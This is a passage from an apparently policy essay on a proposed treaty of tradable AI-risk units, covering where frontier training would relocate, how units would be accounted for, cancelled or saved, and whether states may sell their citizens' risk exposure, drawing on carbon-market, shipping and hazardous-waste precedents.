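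No clearing house could guarantee that buyers would stay. European governments could make CDM credits almost worthless by changing their own rules, and an AI scheme would depend on even fewer buyers. When credit prices collapsed, a wind farm could still sell electricity, but a state without frontier developers would have no other use for its risk units. Relying on them to pay for schools or pensions would therefore be unwise.

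## Moving frontier development to states with spare shares

A state could also use its units to attract developers instead of selling or leasing them. If the treaty counts risk against the country where the work takes place, a developer that is short of units at home can move the work to a populous state with spare units. The host gives up the income from selling or leasing those units but gains jobs, tax revenue and some influence over the developer.

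India is an obvious candidate. In the example with 1,000 units, it receives 180 and uses 10. Suppose an American company needs 30 units to train a new model. At the competitive price of $250 million per unit, the company would pay $7.5 billion to train it in the United States. India could let the company use 30 of its spare units for free if it trained the model in India.

India could have sold the same units for $7.5 billion, so the offer is less generous than it looks. In a competitive market, the two sides gain from the move only if hosting is worth more to India than moving costs the company.

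Moving becomes much more attractive if the United States holds down what sellers receive. Under the tax considered earlier, American companies would pay their own government $230 million for every unit they bought abroad, and India would get only $20 million. A company that needed 30 units could avoid $6.9 billion in tax by training its model in India, and the two could split the savings. Seller states could therefore use the possibility of companies moving to resist a large buyer that pushed the price too low.

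### Three ways to charge for a model

Suppose the company has its headquarters in California and rents a data centre in India, while a team in London runs the training over the internet. The treaty could count the 30 units against the share of the United States, India or the United Kingdom.

| Rule | State charged | Move it rewards | Move it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: where the computers are | India, which then uses 40 of its 180 units | Training in a state with spare units | Moving only the headquarters or the staff |
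| Ownership: where the ultimate parent company has its home | The United States, already far above its 42 units | Moving the headquarters, or selling the project to a foreign company | Renting computers abroad |
| Control: which government can command the people able to start, change, copy or stop the model | The United States, or Britain if the London team can act alone | Moving the decision-makers, or hiding who they are | Moving only the computers |

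Territory is the easiest to check, because a large data centre is hard to hide and uses a lot of electricity. National carbon accounts also follow territory. But a company can copy a finished model out of India in much less time than it took to train, so India might use 30 units on a model that then runs somewhere else.

Assigning risk by ownership stops a company from escaping its home state's limit by renting computers abroad. The United States already uses ownership in its rules on exporting advanced chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply these chips to subsidiaries of companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, restated this in May 2026 (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

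Companies could avoid an ownership rule by changing their legal home. When American companies moved their tax addresses to places like Bermuda, Congress responded in 2004 by treating the new parent company as American if the old shareholders still owned at least 80 per cent of it. An AI treaty would need a similar test and a rule for joint ventures.

Control is most closely tied to the danger, because a model's safety depends heavily on who can copy it or switch it off. But in this example all three governments have some control. India can cut off the electricity, Britain can give orders to the staff, and the United States can give orders to the company. If the treaty counted the project against Britain's equal share of between 8 and 9 units, the project would use more than three times that share. The company could avoid this by transferring a few passwords and job titles to another office,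 and inspectors might not notice.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) suggest taxing tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, at the point of sale. They argue that companies could avoid most other taxes on AI by running their models in low-tax countries, whereas a token tax depends on where the customer is. This could be a good way to raise money, but it would not measure catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous during training, before it has any customers.

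### Factories that stayed and ships that moved

Environmental economists have studied relocation for decades. A pollution haven is a country that attracts dirty industry because its rules are weak. Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions elsewhere when one group of countries cuts its own.

The effects are real but mostly modest. Branger and Quirion combined 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found an average leakage rate of 14 per cent, so a cut of 100 tonnes in one place would lead to 14 extra tonnes elsewhere. Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986 and attributed about a tenth of the growth in trade for the average industry to the cost of pollution rules. Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets imported about 8 per cent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them. Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence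 that the European carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing, although heavy industry received most of its permits free during the period they studied.

Shipping changed much more. A ship is subject mainly to the rules of the country whose flag it flies, and owners can choose the flag of a country with which they have little other connection, known as a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, although most of the owners are in countries such as Greece, China and Japan. Owners can change a ship's flag with some paperwork and a fee, whereas they would have to build a new steelworks to move one.

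A new data centre is like a steelworks, but a training run is more like a ship, because a company can rent computers in another country without moving its staff. Moving could also save much more than avoiding a carbon price does. Thirty units at $250 million each would be a major expense even for a frontier developer, so the modest leakage rates for carbon may understate how many AI projects would move.

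People can move too. Irwin and colleagues cite a study of inventors by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva as evidence that innovative companies move to low-tax countries. The study found that star inventors working abroad respond strongly to top tax rates, while those in their home countries hardly respond. A control rule might therefore lead foreign researchers to move more readily than American ones.

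Companies have a reason to exaggerate the danger of relocation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to countries with little oversight. It notes that China, the rival usually mentioned, has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that a mandatory security review delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. This is a good answer to the claim that any regulation gives China the lead, but it is less relevant to a scheme in which moving to another country could save a developer billions of dollars.

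### What decides where data centres go

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. Speed mattered most. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $543 million over its lifetime, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the site lost typical state tax breaks. Cheap land and labour made little difference, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost and cost about the same everywhere.

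A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. India ranks fifth of the ten countries, but it would overtake the United States if American projects took a year longer. India's disadvantage relative to the United States is therefore less than $543 million for a site of this size.

A frontier developer would need a larger site, and if costs rise in proportion, choosing India for a 1-gigawatt data centre would cost it at most about $5.4 billion. Avoiding the American tax on 30 units would save $6.9 billion, so the move could pay for itself with the first model. Without that tax, and with units at $20 million each, the company would save only $600 million and would probably stay in the United States. These figures exclude the cost of falling behind a competitor during a delay, which could be much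 higher.

India is already attracting large data centre projects. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* (October 2026) counts more than $300 billion of investment commitments in a year, helped by a 20-year tax holiday. Google has committed $15 billion to the area around Visakhapatnam, and the Adani Group plans to invest $100 billion in 5 gigawatts of capacity by 2035, according to IANS's *India among frontrunners in global race for AI data centres* (2026). But the whole country had only 1.6 gigawatts in June 2026. IANS's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) puts the cost of expanding to 6 gigawatts by 2029 at about $110 billion.

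Building in India can also be slow. Rhodium Group reports that a typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals, and that 11 per cent of the country's solar power went unused in the second quarter of 2026 because the grid could not carry it. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors write that a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai took six years to open after the developer bought the land, while the first phase of OpenAI's larger Stargate site in Texas had power in 13 months.

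The Gulf states have energy, money and fast approvals, but few people. The United Arab Emirates would receive only about 1.4 units, so it would have to buy permits for almost any frontier project. Building there has also become riskier. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the country and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war would drop the country from first to sixth in their ranking.

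Regulation has already caused data centres to move in Southeast Asia. Singapore paused approvals for new ones between 2019 and 2022, and Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, grew from almost nothing into a major hub. If shares were allocated by population, Malaysia would have only about 4 units to offer and Indonesia about 35. Power and spare units would therefore often be in different places. India is unusual in having a good supply of both.

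### Whether free permits would keep developers at home

Bornstein and Bedi propose giving AI companies free permits because they "surmise" that companies would otherwise relocate. They call this AI leakage, after carbon leakage, but offer no evidence about AI companies. Their limit covers the power companies use to run models for customers, but not the power they use for training.

Their concern about smaller charges seems exaggerated. They warn that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres would encourage companies to leave. A 100-megawatt site at full power would pay about $46 million a year, or $547 million over twelve years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a single year's delay would cost almost exactly the same amount, so few companies would accept much delay to avoid the tax.

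For larger charges, free permits help only if companies have to stay to receive them. If the United States gave a developer 30 permanent units, the developer could move to India, use Indian units there and sell the American ones for $7.5 billion a year. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this by tying permits to activity:

permits = amount of computation × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

A company that doubles its computation gets twice as many permits, and one that leaves gets none. Regulators can raise the assistance factor for companies that seem likely to leave. But the total number of permits then grows with the industry, which defeats the purpose of a limit on catastrophic risk. If the world total stayed at 1,000 units, the United States would have only 42 of its own to give away. It would have to buy the other 708 that its developers want, for about $177 billion a year in a competitive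 market.

Free permits are also meant for a different problem, that of factories moving to places without a carbon cap. Under a worldwide cap on AI risk, a developer that moves from California to India uses Indian units instead of American ones, and the permitted total stays the same. The developer could still move to a state outside the treaty, but governments could prevent that more directly by refusing to supply chips.

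### American control over the chips

The United States can influence where developers go because its export rules cover most advanced AI chips. In November 2026 it extended those rules to remote access. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked buildings. Data centres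 that already provide this service have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might divert them to China. Companies with American parents are exempt, though their suppliers must report the transactions. An American company can therefore build in Indonesia more easily than an Indonesian one.

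These controls would weaken seller states under territorial accounting. Rhodium Group had expected Chinese developers to rent India's spare computers for as long as American rules allowed it. If those developers now need a licence that Washington is unlikely to grant, India can offer its units to American companies but hardly to Chinese ones, which would again leave it with close to a single buyer.

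The US government may also try to keep its companies at home. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump promised a "tremendous tax" on such projects and said the government would not allow one planned in Finland. He had not yet discussed the idea with officials and gave no details. *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (Outlook India, 2026) asks whether the tax could affect $160 billion of planned investment in India. Such a tax could cancel out whatever a developer saved by using Indian units.

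### What the host would gain

A host state may get little more than a fee, judging by flags of convenience. Liberia has one of the world's largest shipping registers but never became a major shipping power, and an American company runs the register from Virginia.

A state gains more from hosting data centres than from lending its flag, because data centres need land, power and workers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a host government can tax the operator, inspect the site and insist on local partners. But the government does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains there, and it still depends on foreign suppliers for chips and updates. Rhodium Group finds that India's new computers will mainly serve customers abroad, and that Indian states have offered incentives in return for jobs that the industry cannot provide.

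In the example, the researchers stay in London and the company keeps the model. India would gain construction work, some technical jobs and whatever tax it had not waived. It would also gain some leverage, since it could threaten to close the data centre. If Indian engineers joined the research, frontier skills could spread to India. That would help India's economy, but it might create another frontier developer that needed units and competed with the first.

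### Whether moving would make AI more dangerous

Moving development to another state can increase the actual risk even if the total number of units stays the same. A host state that wants the investment has a reason to accept low risk estimates, and a small state may have no experts to challenge them.

Security matters as much, because a company's headquarters may be well protected while a rented site abroad has more contractors, weaker defences or a hostile neighbour. If thieves copy the model and run it in a state outside the treaty, they create a second source of risk that no state's share covers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry in particular about the Gulf governments' close ties to China and about military attacks.

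Moving frontier development to another state could sometimes reduce risk. If a project moved from the United States to India, for example, Indian inspectors might notice a problem that American inspectors had missed, and the Indian government could shut down the data centre even if the American government wanted it to continue. This protection depends on India having the necessary expertise and being willing to use it.

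Port inspections have partly made up for weak supervision in shipping. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Some open registers, including Liberia's, now do fairly well in these inspections, because owners lose money if ports keep detaining their ships.

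Chip suppliers could play the part of the ports by selling only to data centres that accepted the treaty's own inspectors, so a host could not attract developers by being lenient. The treaty could then count the 30 units against the parent company's home state and give the host a separate right to stop the work. Buyer states would have no easy way around their limits, and at least two governments would be responsible for safety. Populous states might object, because they could no longer use their units to attract data centres and would have to sell or lease them instead.

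## Leaving shares unused, cancelling them or saving them

A government may not want to sell its units, lease them or use them to attract developers, so the treaty needs a rule for what happens to them. The table shows four possible rules for the 25 units that the state with 200 million people receives each year, assuming competing buyers.

| Rule for 25 unsold units | Total risk | Price per unit | The state's bargaining position |
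|---|---|---|---|
| They lapse at the end of the year | Falls by 25 units | Rises from $250 million to $262.5 million if buyers expect it | Weakens as the deadline approaches |
| The state cancels them | Falls by 25 units | Rises to $262.5 million | Nothing left to sell until next year |
| They return to a common pool, which sells them | Does not fall | Stays at $250 million | Lost, because the pool decides |
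| The state saves them | Falls now but may rise later | Rises now and falls later | Stronger, because the state can wait |

Letting units lapse reduces risk by the same amount as cancelling them, but a government that plans to let its units lapse can still change its mind. In December, when the units are about to become worthless, it might accept a very low offer for them. If it cancels them in January, it can't sell them later, and developers know from the start that fewer units are available.

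Cancelling one year's units does not bind the next government, which will receive 25 more. To bind later governments, the state would have to cancel the share itself. Even that would achieve nothing if the other governments then raised the world allowance by the same amount.

A common pool suits buyers best. But if the pool sells whatever shares states leave unused, a government that leaves its shares unused because it objects to frontier AI gives up the income from selling them without making anyone safer.

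### Why each state would rather let others cancel

India could make the largest difference. If it cancelled all 180 of its units, the permitted risk for the year would fall from 0.100 to 0.082 per cent. Everyone would benefit equally, so about 1.18 million of the 1.44 million expected deaths prevented would be in other countries.

India would bear the losses alone. It would give up $42.5 billion by not selling 170 units, and its own developers would have to stop using the other 10. With fewer units for sale, the price of each would rise to $335 million. The remaining sellers, excluding China, would earn about $44 billion more and would also be safer.

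Small states have even less reason to cancel. One unit represents 8,000 expected deaths worldwide, so a government that sells it for $250 million receives about $31,000 per expected death. If the government counts only its own citizens' deaths, the figure is about $174,000 in India, $1.25 million in the state with 200 million people, and $625 million in Iceland. Such a government would cancel a unit only if it valued preventing one of those deaths at more than that amount. These figures leave out future generations, and including them would make cancelling more worthwhile for every state.

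Suppose ten states, each with 200 million people, value preventing a citizen's death at $500,000. Cancelling 25 units is worth $2.5 billion to the state that does it, but selling them brings in $6.25 billion, so each state sells. If all ten cancelled 25 units, each would gain safety worth $25 billion. But each would do better by selling its own units while the other nine cancelled theirs, because it would still gain $22.5 billion in safety and would earn at least $6.25 billion from the sale.

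The ten could solve this by each promising to cancel only if all the others did, and the registry could then cancel all 250 units at the same time. Agreeing on a lower world allowance would have the same effect on risk and would spread the reduction over every state.

A very low price would also make cancelling more attractive. If a single buyer offered only $20 million a unit, the 25 units would bring in $500 million, less than the $2.5 billion that cancelling them is worth. Each of the ten states would then cancel without waiting for the others, so a buyer that pushed the price too low might find few units for sale.

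### The surplus Kyoto allowances

The Kyoto Protocol produced far more unused allowances than anyone wanted to buy. Point Carbon's *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012) estimated that countries would have allowances for 13.1 billion tonnes left over from the first period, 2008 to 2012. Russia held 5.9 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion, Poland 750 million and Romania 670 million. Excluding Canada, which had withdrawn, the countries short of allowances needed only 11.5 million, less than a thousandth of the surplus.

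Governments had sold just 314 million allowances in 56 deals by September 2012. The price fell from about €14 in 2008 to less than €2. European buyers did not want to pay for emission cuts that had happened anyway, so sellers promised to spend the money on environmental projects. Some sellers stopped trading when the price became too low to pay for credible projects.

Kyoto's rules let countries carry all their unused allowances into the second period, 2013 to 2020. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) describes how governments kept that right at Doha in 2012 but made it much less useful. A country could use its old allowances to meet its own target, but it could buy them from others only up to 2 per cent of its original allocation. Countries without a target in the second period, such as Russia, could not sell theirs to countries that had one. Australia, Japan,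 Norway, Switzerland and two smaller countries also promised not to buy any.

Another Doha rule dealt with new surpluses by making each country cancel any part of its second-period allocation above its average emissions in 2008–2010. Kollmuss reports that this would remove 3.6 billion allowances and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine alone would lose 2.5 billion. It threatened to leave the second period, as did Belarus and Kazakhstan.

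Voluntary cancellation came later and was much smaller. During the Paris conference in December 2015, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that they would cancel 634.9 million allowances from the first period. The Government of Sweden's *Five EU Member States decide to cancel surplus of Kyoto Protocol units* (2015) presents this as a signal of support for an ambitious agreement. Carbon Market Watch welcomed the cancellation in *Five EU countries cancel surplus Kyoto Protocol units* (2015) but put the whole surplus at 11 billion, so the five countries cancelled less than 6 per cent of it. They also gave up very little money, because hardly anyone needed the allowances. Even at €2 each, they would have been worth less than €1.3 billion.

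Russia and Ukraine, which held most of the surplus, did not join in. Kyoto therefore gives no example of a government that cancelled a large number of valuable allowances, which is what India would have to do.

### How the European market removes unused permits

The European Union's carbon market relies on an automatic rule instead. Each year the Commission counts the permits in circulation, and a reserve then adjusts how many governments can auction. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out the thresholds:

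- Above 1,096 million permits, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of the total.
- Between 833 and 1,096 million, it takes in everything over 833 million.
- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million for auction.

There were 1,023 million permits in circulation at the end of 2025, so 190 million will go into the reserve in the year from September 2026. Since 2023, permits in the reserve above a ceiling have become invalid. The European Parliament puts the number invalidated so far at 3.2 billion. Holders voluntarily cancelled 739,044 permits between 2013 and 2025, about one for every 4,300 that the rule removed. This is consistent with free-riding, although few companies would give up valuable permits in any case.

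The automatic rule can also undo a voluntary cancellation. Suppose campaigners had bought and cancelled another million permits in 2025. The Commission would have counted a million fewer in circulation, so the reserve would have taken in a million fewer and governments would have auctioned a million more. Without the campaign, those million permits would have entered the reserve and been invalidated because of its 400 million ceiling, so the cancellation would not have reduced the total number of usable permits. To avoid this, an AI treaty with a similar reserve would have to keep counting cancelled units as in circulation.

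Governments can also change the rule when permits become scarce. The ceiling at first depended on how many permits were auctioned the previous year, but a 2023 law fixed it at 400 million. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop invalidating permits. Negotiators agreed in October to keep invalidating them but raise the ceiling to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that the European Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions.

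The Commission's figures imply that the reserve will hold about 647 million permits at the end of 2026. The old ceiling would invalidate about 247 million of them in January, but the new one would invalidate none. Companies may be able to use those permits in a later decade.

Better evidence of safety would be a more sensible reason than scarcity to release units from a reserve for AI risk. The reserve should not copy the European rule, which releases permits when they are scarce because scarcity can make electricity and steel too expensive. Scarce risk units would mean that developers wanted to do more dangerous work than the treaty allowed, and the limit exists to prevent that extra work.

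### Why saving risk differs from saving carbon

Hazards add up over time, so a unit used in 2035 adds as much to the total as a unit used in 2030. Carbon is similar, since a tonne causes roughly the same warming whenever a country emits it. If units only measured risk and assessors never made mistakes, saving units would not increase the total.

But saving units could let a developer take a larger step in one year than the yearly limit would allow. Suppose the 688 spare units in the earlier market example stay unsold each year for five years. The holders then have 3,440 units, enough for one developer to take a 3,000-unit step to a far more capable model in a single year. Without saving, the whole world could use only 1,000 units that year, so the developer would have to proceed in stages. A single large step could produce a model that nobody knows how to control, whereas saved carbon permits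 might let a country run its existing power stations harder for a while.

Mistakes in assessing the risk would also matter more. If assessors had underestimated the risk of the 3,000-unit step tenfold, the true chance of catastrophe would be about 3 per cent in one year. If the work were spread over several years, they might notice the error after the first stage.

The best argument for saving is that safety research may make the same work less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a year of ordinary safety research removes almost two-thirds of later hazard. After a year's wait, the 3,000-unit step would need only about 1,070 units, and the state with 200 million people could use its 25 saved units to do a project that needs 70 today.

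The benefit of waiting depends largely on what developers do in the meantime. If they stopped dedicated safety research and used all their compute to serve customers, they would learn half as fast, and the step would still need about 1,790 units a year later. By contrast, Gan considers a developer that spends a whole year only on safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, even if safety research is about 30 per cent less productive than the main scenario assumes. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but they are a good reason to let developers postpone risk.

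Waiting also lets computing power build up. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could leave a lot of unused compute, which it calls "dry tinder", and that AI might advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Gan calculates that if a pause froze the frontier, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years of growth in compute. This could weaken the pause by giving the country's rival much less time to notice and respond.

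A large stock of saved units would add to this problem, because a country could use it to make the same dash legally. The country's rivals might not know whether it was saving for emergencies or preparing to overtake them, and could start building stocks of their own.

### Limits, expiry dates and discounts

A treaty could restrict saving in several ways. The table shows how many units holders would have after ten years if they left the same 688 units unsold every year, and how much risk the world could then legally create in the following year.

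| Rule | Saved by the state with 200 million people | Saved by all holders | Most risk allowed in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 250 | 6,880 | 7,880 |
| Each state may save at most one year's unsold units | 25 | 688 | 1,688 |
| Units expire after three years | 75 | 2,064 | 3,064 |
| Saved units shrink by 20 per cent a year | 89 | 2,457 | 3,457 |
| The world may use at most 100 saved units a year | 250 | 6,880 | 1,100 |

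Expiry dates are simple, but they encourage people to use units just before the deadline and can make the price collapse. In the first crash of European carbon prices, companies could not keep spare permits beyond 2007, and the price fell from about €30 to almost zero, according to Point Carbon. If AI units became nearly worthless, developers could run risky projects that they would not have paid for at the normal price.

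A discount on saved shares avoids the sudden deadline and permanently removes some risk, and it need not discourage useful waiting. At 20 per cent a year, 25 saved units shrink to 20 after one year, but in Gan's scenario those 20 would then cover a project that needs 56 today. Only a discount of more than about 64 per cent would cancel out the gain from a year of safety research.

Limiting how many saved units the world may use each year is the most direct protection against a sudden leap in risk. But holders would compete to use their units within the limit, and the treaty would need an auction or a queue to choose between them. This limit combined with a modest discount still seems the best choice, because it would let states wait for safer methods without letting anyone take ten years of risk at once.

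### Use-it-or-lose-it rules

Buyers might instead demand that states lose any share they do not use. Such rules are common for scarce public resources. Under European Union law, an airline normally keeps an airport slot for the next season only if it uses the slot at least 80 per cent of the time. When travel collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their slots, and the EU suspended the rule that March.

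Radio licences often require companies to build a network by a certain date. In 2025 the American regulator questioned whether EchoStar was using its mobile frequencies enough. Within months, the company agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The threat of losing the licences helped persuade EchoStar to sell, and it got a high price because more than one company wanted them. A state that had to sell its risk units to a single buyer could expect much less.

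Use-it-or-lose-it rules make sense for landing slots and radio frequencies because an unused slot wastes runway capacity and an unused frequency carries no calls. They don't suit AI risk, because the public benefits when a state leaves a risk unit unused. Such a rule would punish that state and might lead it to approve a pointless project with a small chance of killing everyone, just as an airline might fly an empty plane to keep its slot.

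The Doha rule that tied allocations to recent emissions was a mild version of use-it-or-lose-it. It made sense for carbon because it applied to allowances that countries had gained without any effort to cut emissions, and it cancelled them instead of giving them to other countries. An AI treaty that tied shares to recent use would return to grandfathering.

Buyers' one legitimate worry is that China could buy units it did not need and leave them idle to hold back American developers. Everyone would be safer that year, but the United States might leave the treaty. A cap on how many units one country may buy would deal with this without taking shares from states that never wanted to use them.

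### A limit that depends on idle shares

Governments might set a high allowance because they expect many states not to sell. Suppose they want about 656 units of actual risk, so they issue 1,000 and assume that half of the 688 spare units will stay unused. If they are right, the chance of catastrophe is 0.066 per cent. But a debt crisis, an election or an offer of $250 million a unit could persuade the reluctant states to sell, and the risk would rise to 0.1 per cent without anyone breaking the treaty. If states could save units without restriction, ten years of unused shares would add another 3,440 units that somebody could use later.

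Kyoto's limits were loose in this way. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of the 36 countries that took part fully emitted more than their targets, and all nine complied after trading. But because of the surplus, members could have emitted 13 billion tonnes more and still complied. Emissions stayed lower largely because Eastern European economies had shrunk and a recession had hit the West, not because of the total allowance.

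An allowance is a real limit only if governments would accept the risk with every unit in use. If they want 656 units in use, they should issue 656, and the state with 200 million people would get about 16 instead of 25. Some states might still cancel units, which would slow frontier development more than the governments intended. They could correct that by raising the allowance the following year, but they might have no chance to correct an allowance that was too high.

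## Whether a state may sell its citizens' exposure to risk

A government that sells an idle risk unit receives money for letting a foreign developer do work that could kill its own citizens. Four claims support its right to do so:

1. Governments already accept risks on their citizens' behalf in exchange for benefits.
2. The sale is voluntary, so both governments expect to gain from it.
3. The money can do a great deal of good in a poor country.
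4. The treaty fixes the world's total risk, so a sale only changes who creates it.

If all four claims were entirely true, banning sales would protect nobody and keep poor countries poorer. Each is partly true, but together they treat exposure to AI risk as something each state owns separately, like land, even though a global catastrophe would reach everyone.

### Risks that governments already accept

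Governments allow road traffic and license dams and nuclear power stations, although they know that accidents will kill some people. They have little choice, because if everyone had a right not to face any risk without agreeing to it, nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two possible solutions: a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, and a rule that people may impose risks if they pay compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both.

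A threshold would fail for AI if it applied to each sale separately. Suppose a state may impose a risk of up to 30 in a million a year. The state with 200 million people could sell its 25 units and stay below the threshold. But if 27 states of that size did the same, together they would expose everyone to a risk of 675 in a million. The threshold has to apply to the total, as the world allowance does.

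Ferretti's *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation* distinguishes compensating everyone who faces a risk from compensating only those whom it eventually harms. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) considers the second group, people who suffer severe harm from risky activities that benefit society. For extinction, only compensating everyone who faces the risk would work.

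It is harder to say what people have lost if the catastrophe never comes. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) describes a popular answer, which is that risk is itself harmful, for example because it frustrates people's preferences or interferes with their control over their own lives. If so, someone who strongly objects to frontier AI loses more from a sale than a neighbour who does not care, and an equal payment will not fully compensate both.

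Governments also give up a lot to avoid some risks. Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* that the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's output when people limited their activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3 per cent. That death rate equals 3,000 risk units, or three years of the world allowance in the earlier example. So the fact that governments accept some dangers does not settle whether they should accept this one. A government that licenses a dam can inspect it, and its citizens get the electricity, whereas a government that sells its risk units outright gets money but no control over the developer.

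### The trade in hazardous waste

The closest precedent is the toxic waste trade of the 1980s, in which companies in rich countries paid poorer countries to take their waste. Survie's *Toxic waste in Africa* reports that African countries accepted waste for $2.50 to $40 a ton, while disposal in an industrial country cost $75 to $300.

In 1988 Guinea-Bissau considered importing millions of tons of toxic waste from Europe, North America and Australia to raise its national income and reduce its debts. Mark Montgomery, in *Sustainable Development or Environmental Imperialism?*, writes that the government declined because of political pressure, especially from overseas, and not because it had concluded that the environmental risks outweighed the economic benefits. This complicates the case for banning sales of risk units. Poverty and debt can push a government into a bad deal, but forbidding the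 deal leaves the country just as poor unless someone replaces the money.

Outsiders had better reasons to interfere in other cases. Benin's government signed a contract that year to take up to 50 million tons of toxic waste over ten years. Mandala Projects, a collection of case studies, also cites a press report that the Abomey region was chosen for a shipment of nuclear waste because it was the centre of opposition to the regime.

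Nigerian authorities found more than 2,000 drums of Italian chemical waste in the backyard of an unsuspecting farmer in the village of Koko. The drums leaked and several villagers became seriously ill, according to the Environment & Society Portal. Nigeria seized an Italian ship and withdrew its ambassador. When Italy took the waste back, people in the port of Manfredonia went on strike for more than a month to keep one of the ships out.

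Lawrence Summers, then the World Bank's chief economist, made the economic case for such trade in an internal memo (*The Lawrence Summers Memo*, 1991). He measured the cost of harmful pollution by the earnings that people lose through illness and death. An illness that takes away ten years of work costs $500,000 where people earn $50,000 a year and $10,000 where they earn $1,000. The cheapest place for toxic waste is therefore the country with the lowest wages. Summers called the logic of this conclusion "impeccable", but later said that the passage was ironic.

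Governments had already begun to restrict the trade in hazardous waste. The Basel Convention, adopted in 1989, forbids an exporting state to allow a shipment until the importing state has agreed in writing. The exporter has to explain the likely effects on health and the environment, and a contract must provide for safe handling. The state that produced the waste cannot transfer to the importer its duty to ensure that the waste is managed safely.

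African governments went further with the Bamako Convention (1991), which took effect in 1998. Members must ban all imports of hazardous waste from outside the treaty "for any reason" and treat importing it as a crime, rather than each government deciding for itself whether to accept the waste. The convention also directs members to prevent pollution instead of permitting it up to the amount that nature can supposedly absorb.

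In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention adopted an amendment that bans exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to all others. The Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) explains that some saw the ban as a way to help developing countries that struggled to control imports of waste they could not manage safely. The ban took effect only in December 2019. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) reports that 97 countries had ratified it, not including the United States, Japan, India or Brazil. The ban binds only exporting states that have accepted it and sets no duties for importers, according to the Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*.

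Many governments decided that an importing government's consent was not enough. Their reasons also apply to risk units, because a state that sells them may have few experts, and the people it endangers may never receive the money.

But the comparison with waste exports is imperfect. Exporters of waste move the danger away from their own citizens. An American developer that buys risk units from India endangers Americans as much as Indians, so the United States has its own reason to be careful. However, imported waste mostly harms people in the importing country, whose government at least agreed to take it, while the risk a unit permits also falls on people in every country that had no part in the sale.

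### Selling everyone else's exposure

The world has about 8.3 billion people (earlier examples rounded this to 8 billion), so each unit represents 8,300 expected deaths. When the state with 200 million people sells a unit, almost 98 per cent of the risk falls on people its government does not represent.

A defender of sales can reply that every member accepted the allowance of 1,000 units when it signed the treaty. Each government knew that the others might use or sell everything they held, so no sale exposes anyone to more risk than their own government agreed to. This is a good answer to a member that accuses the seller of breaking the agreement.

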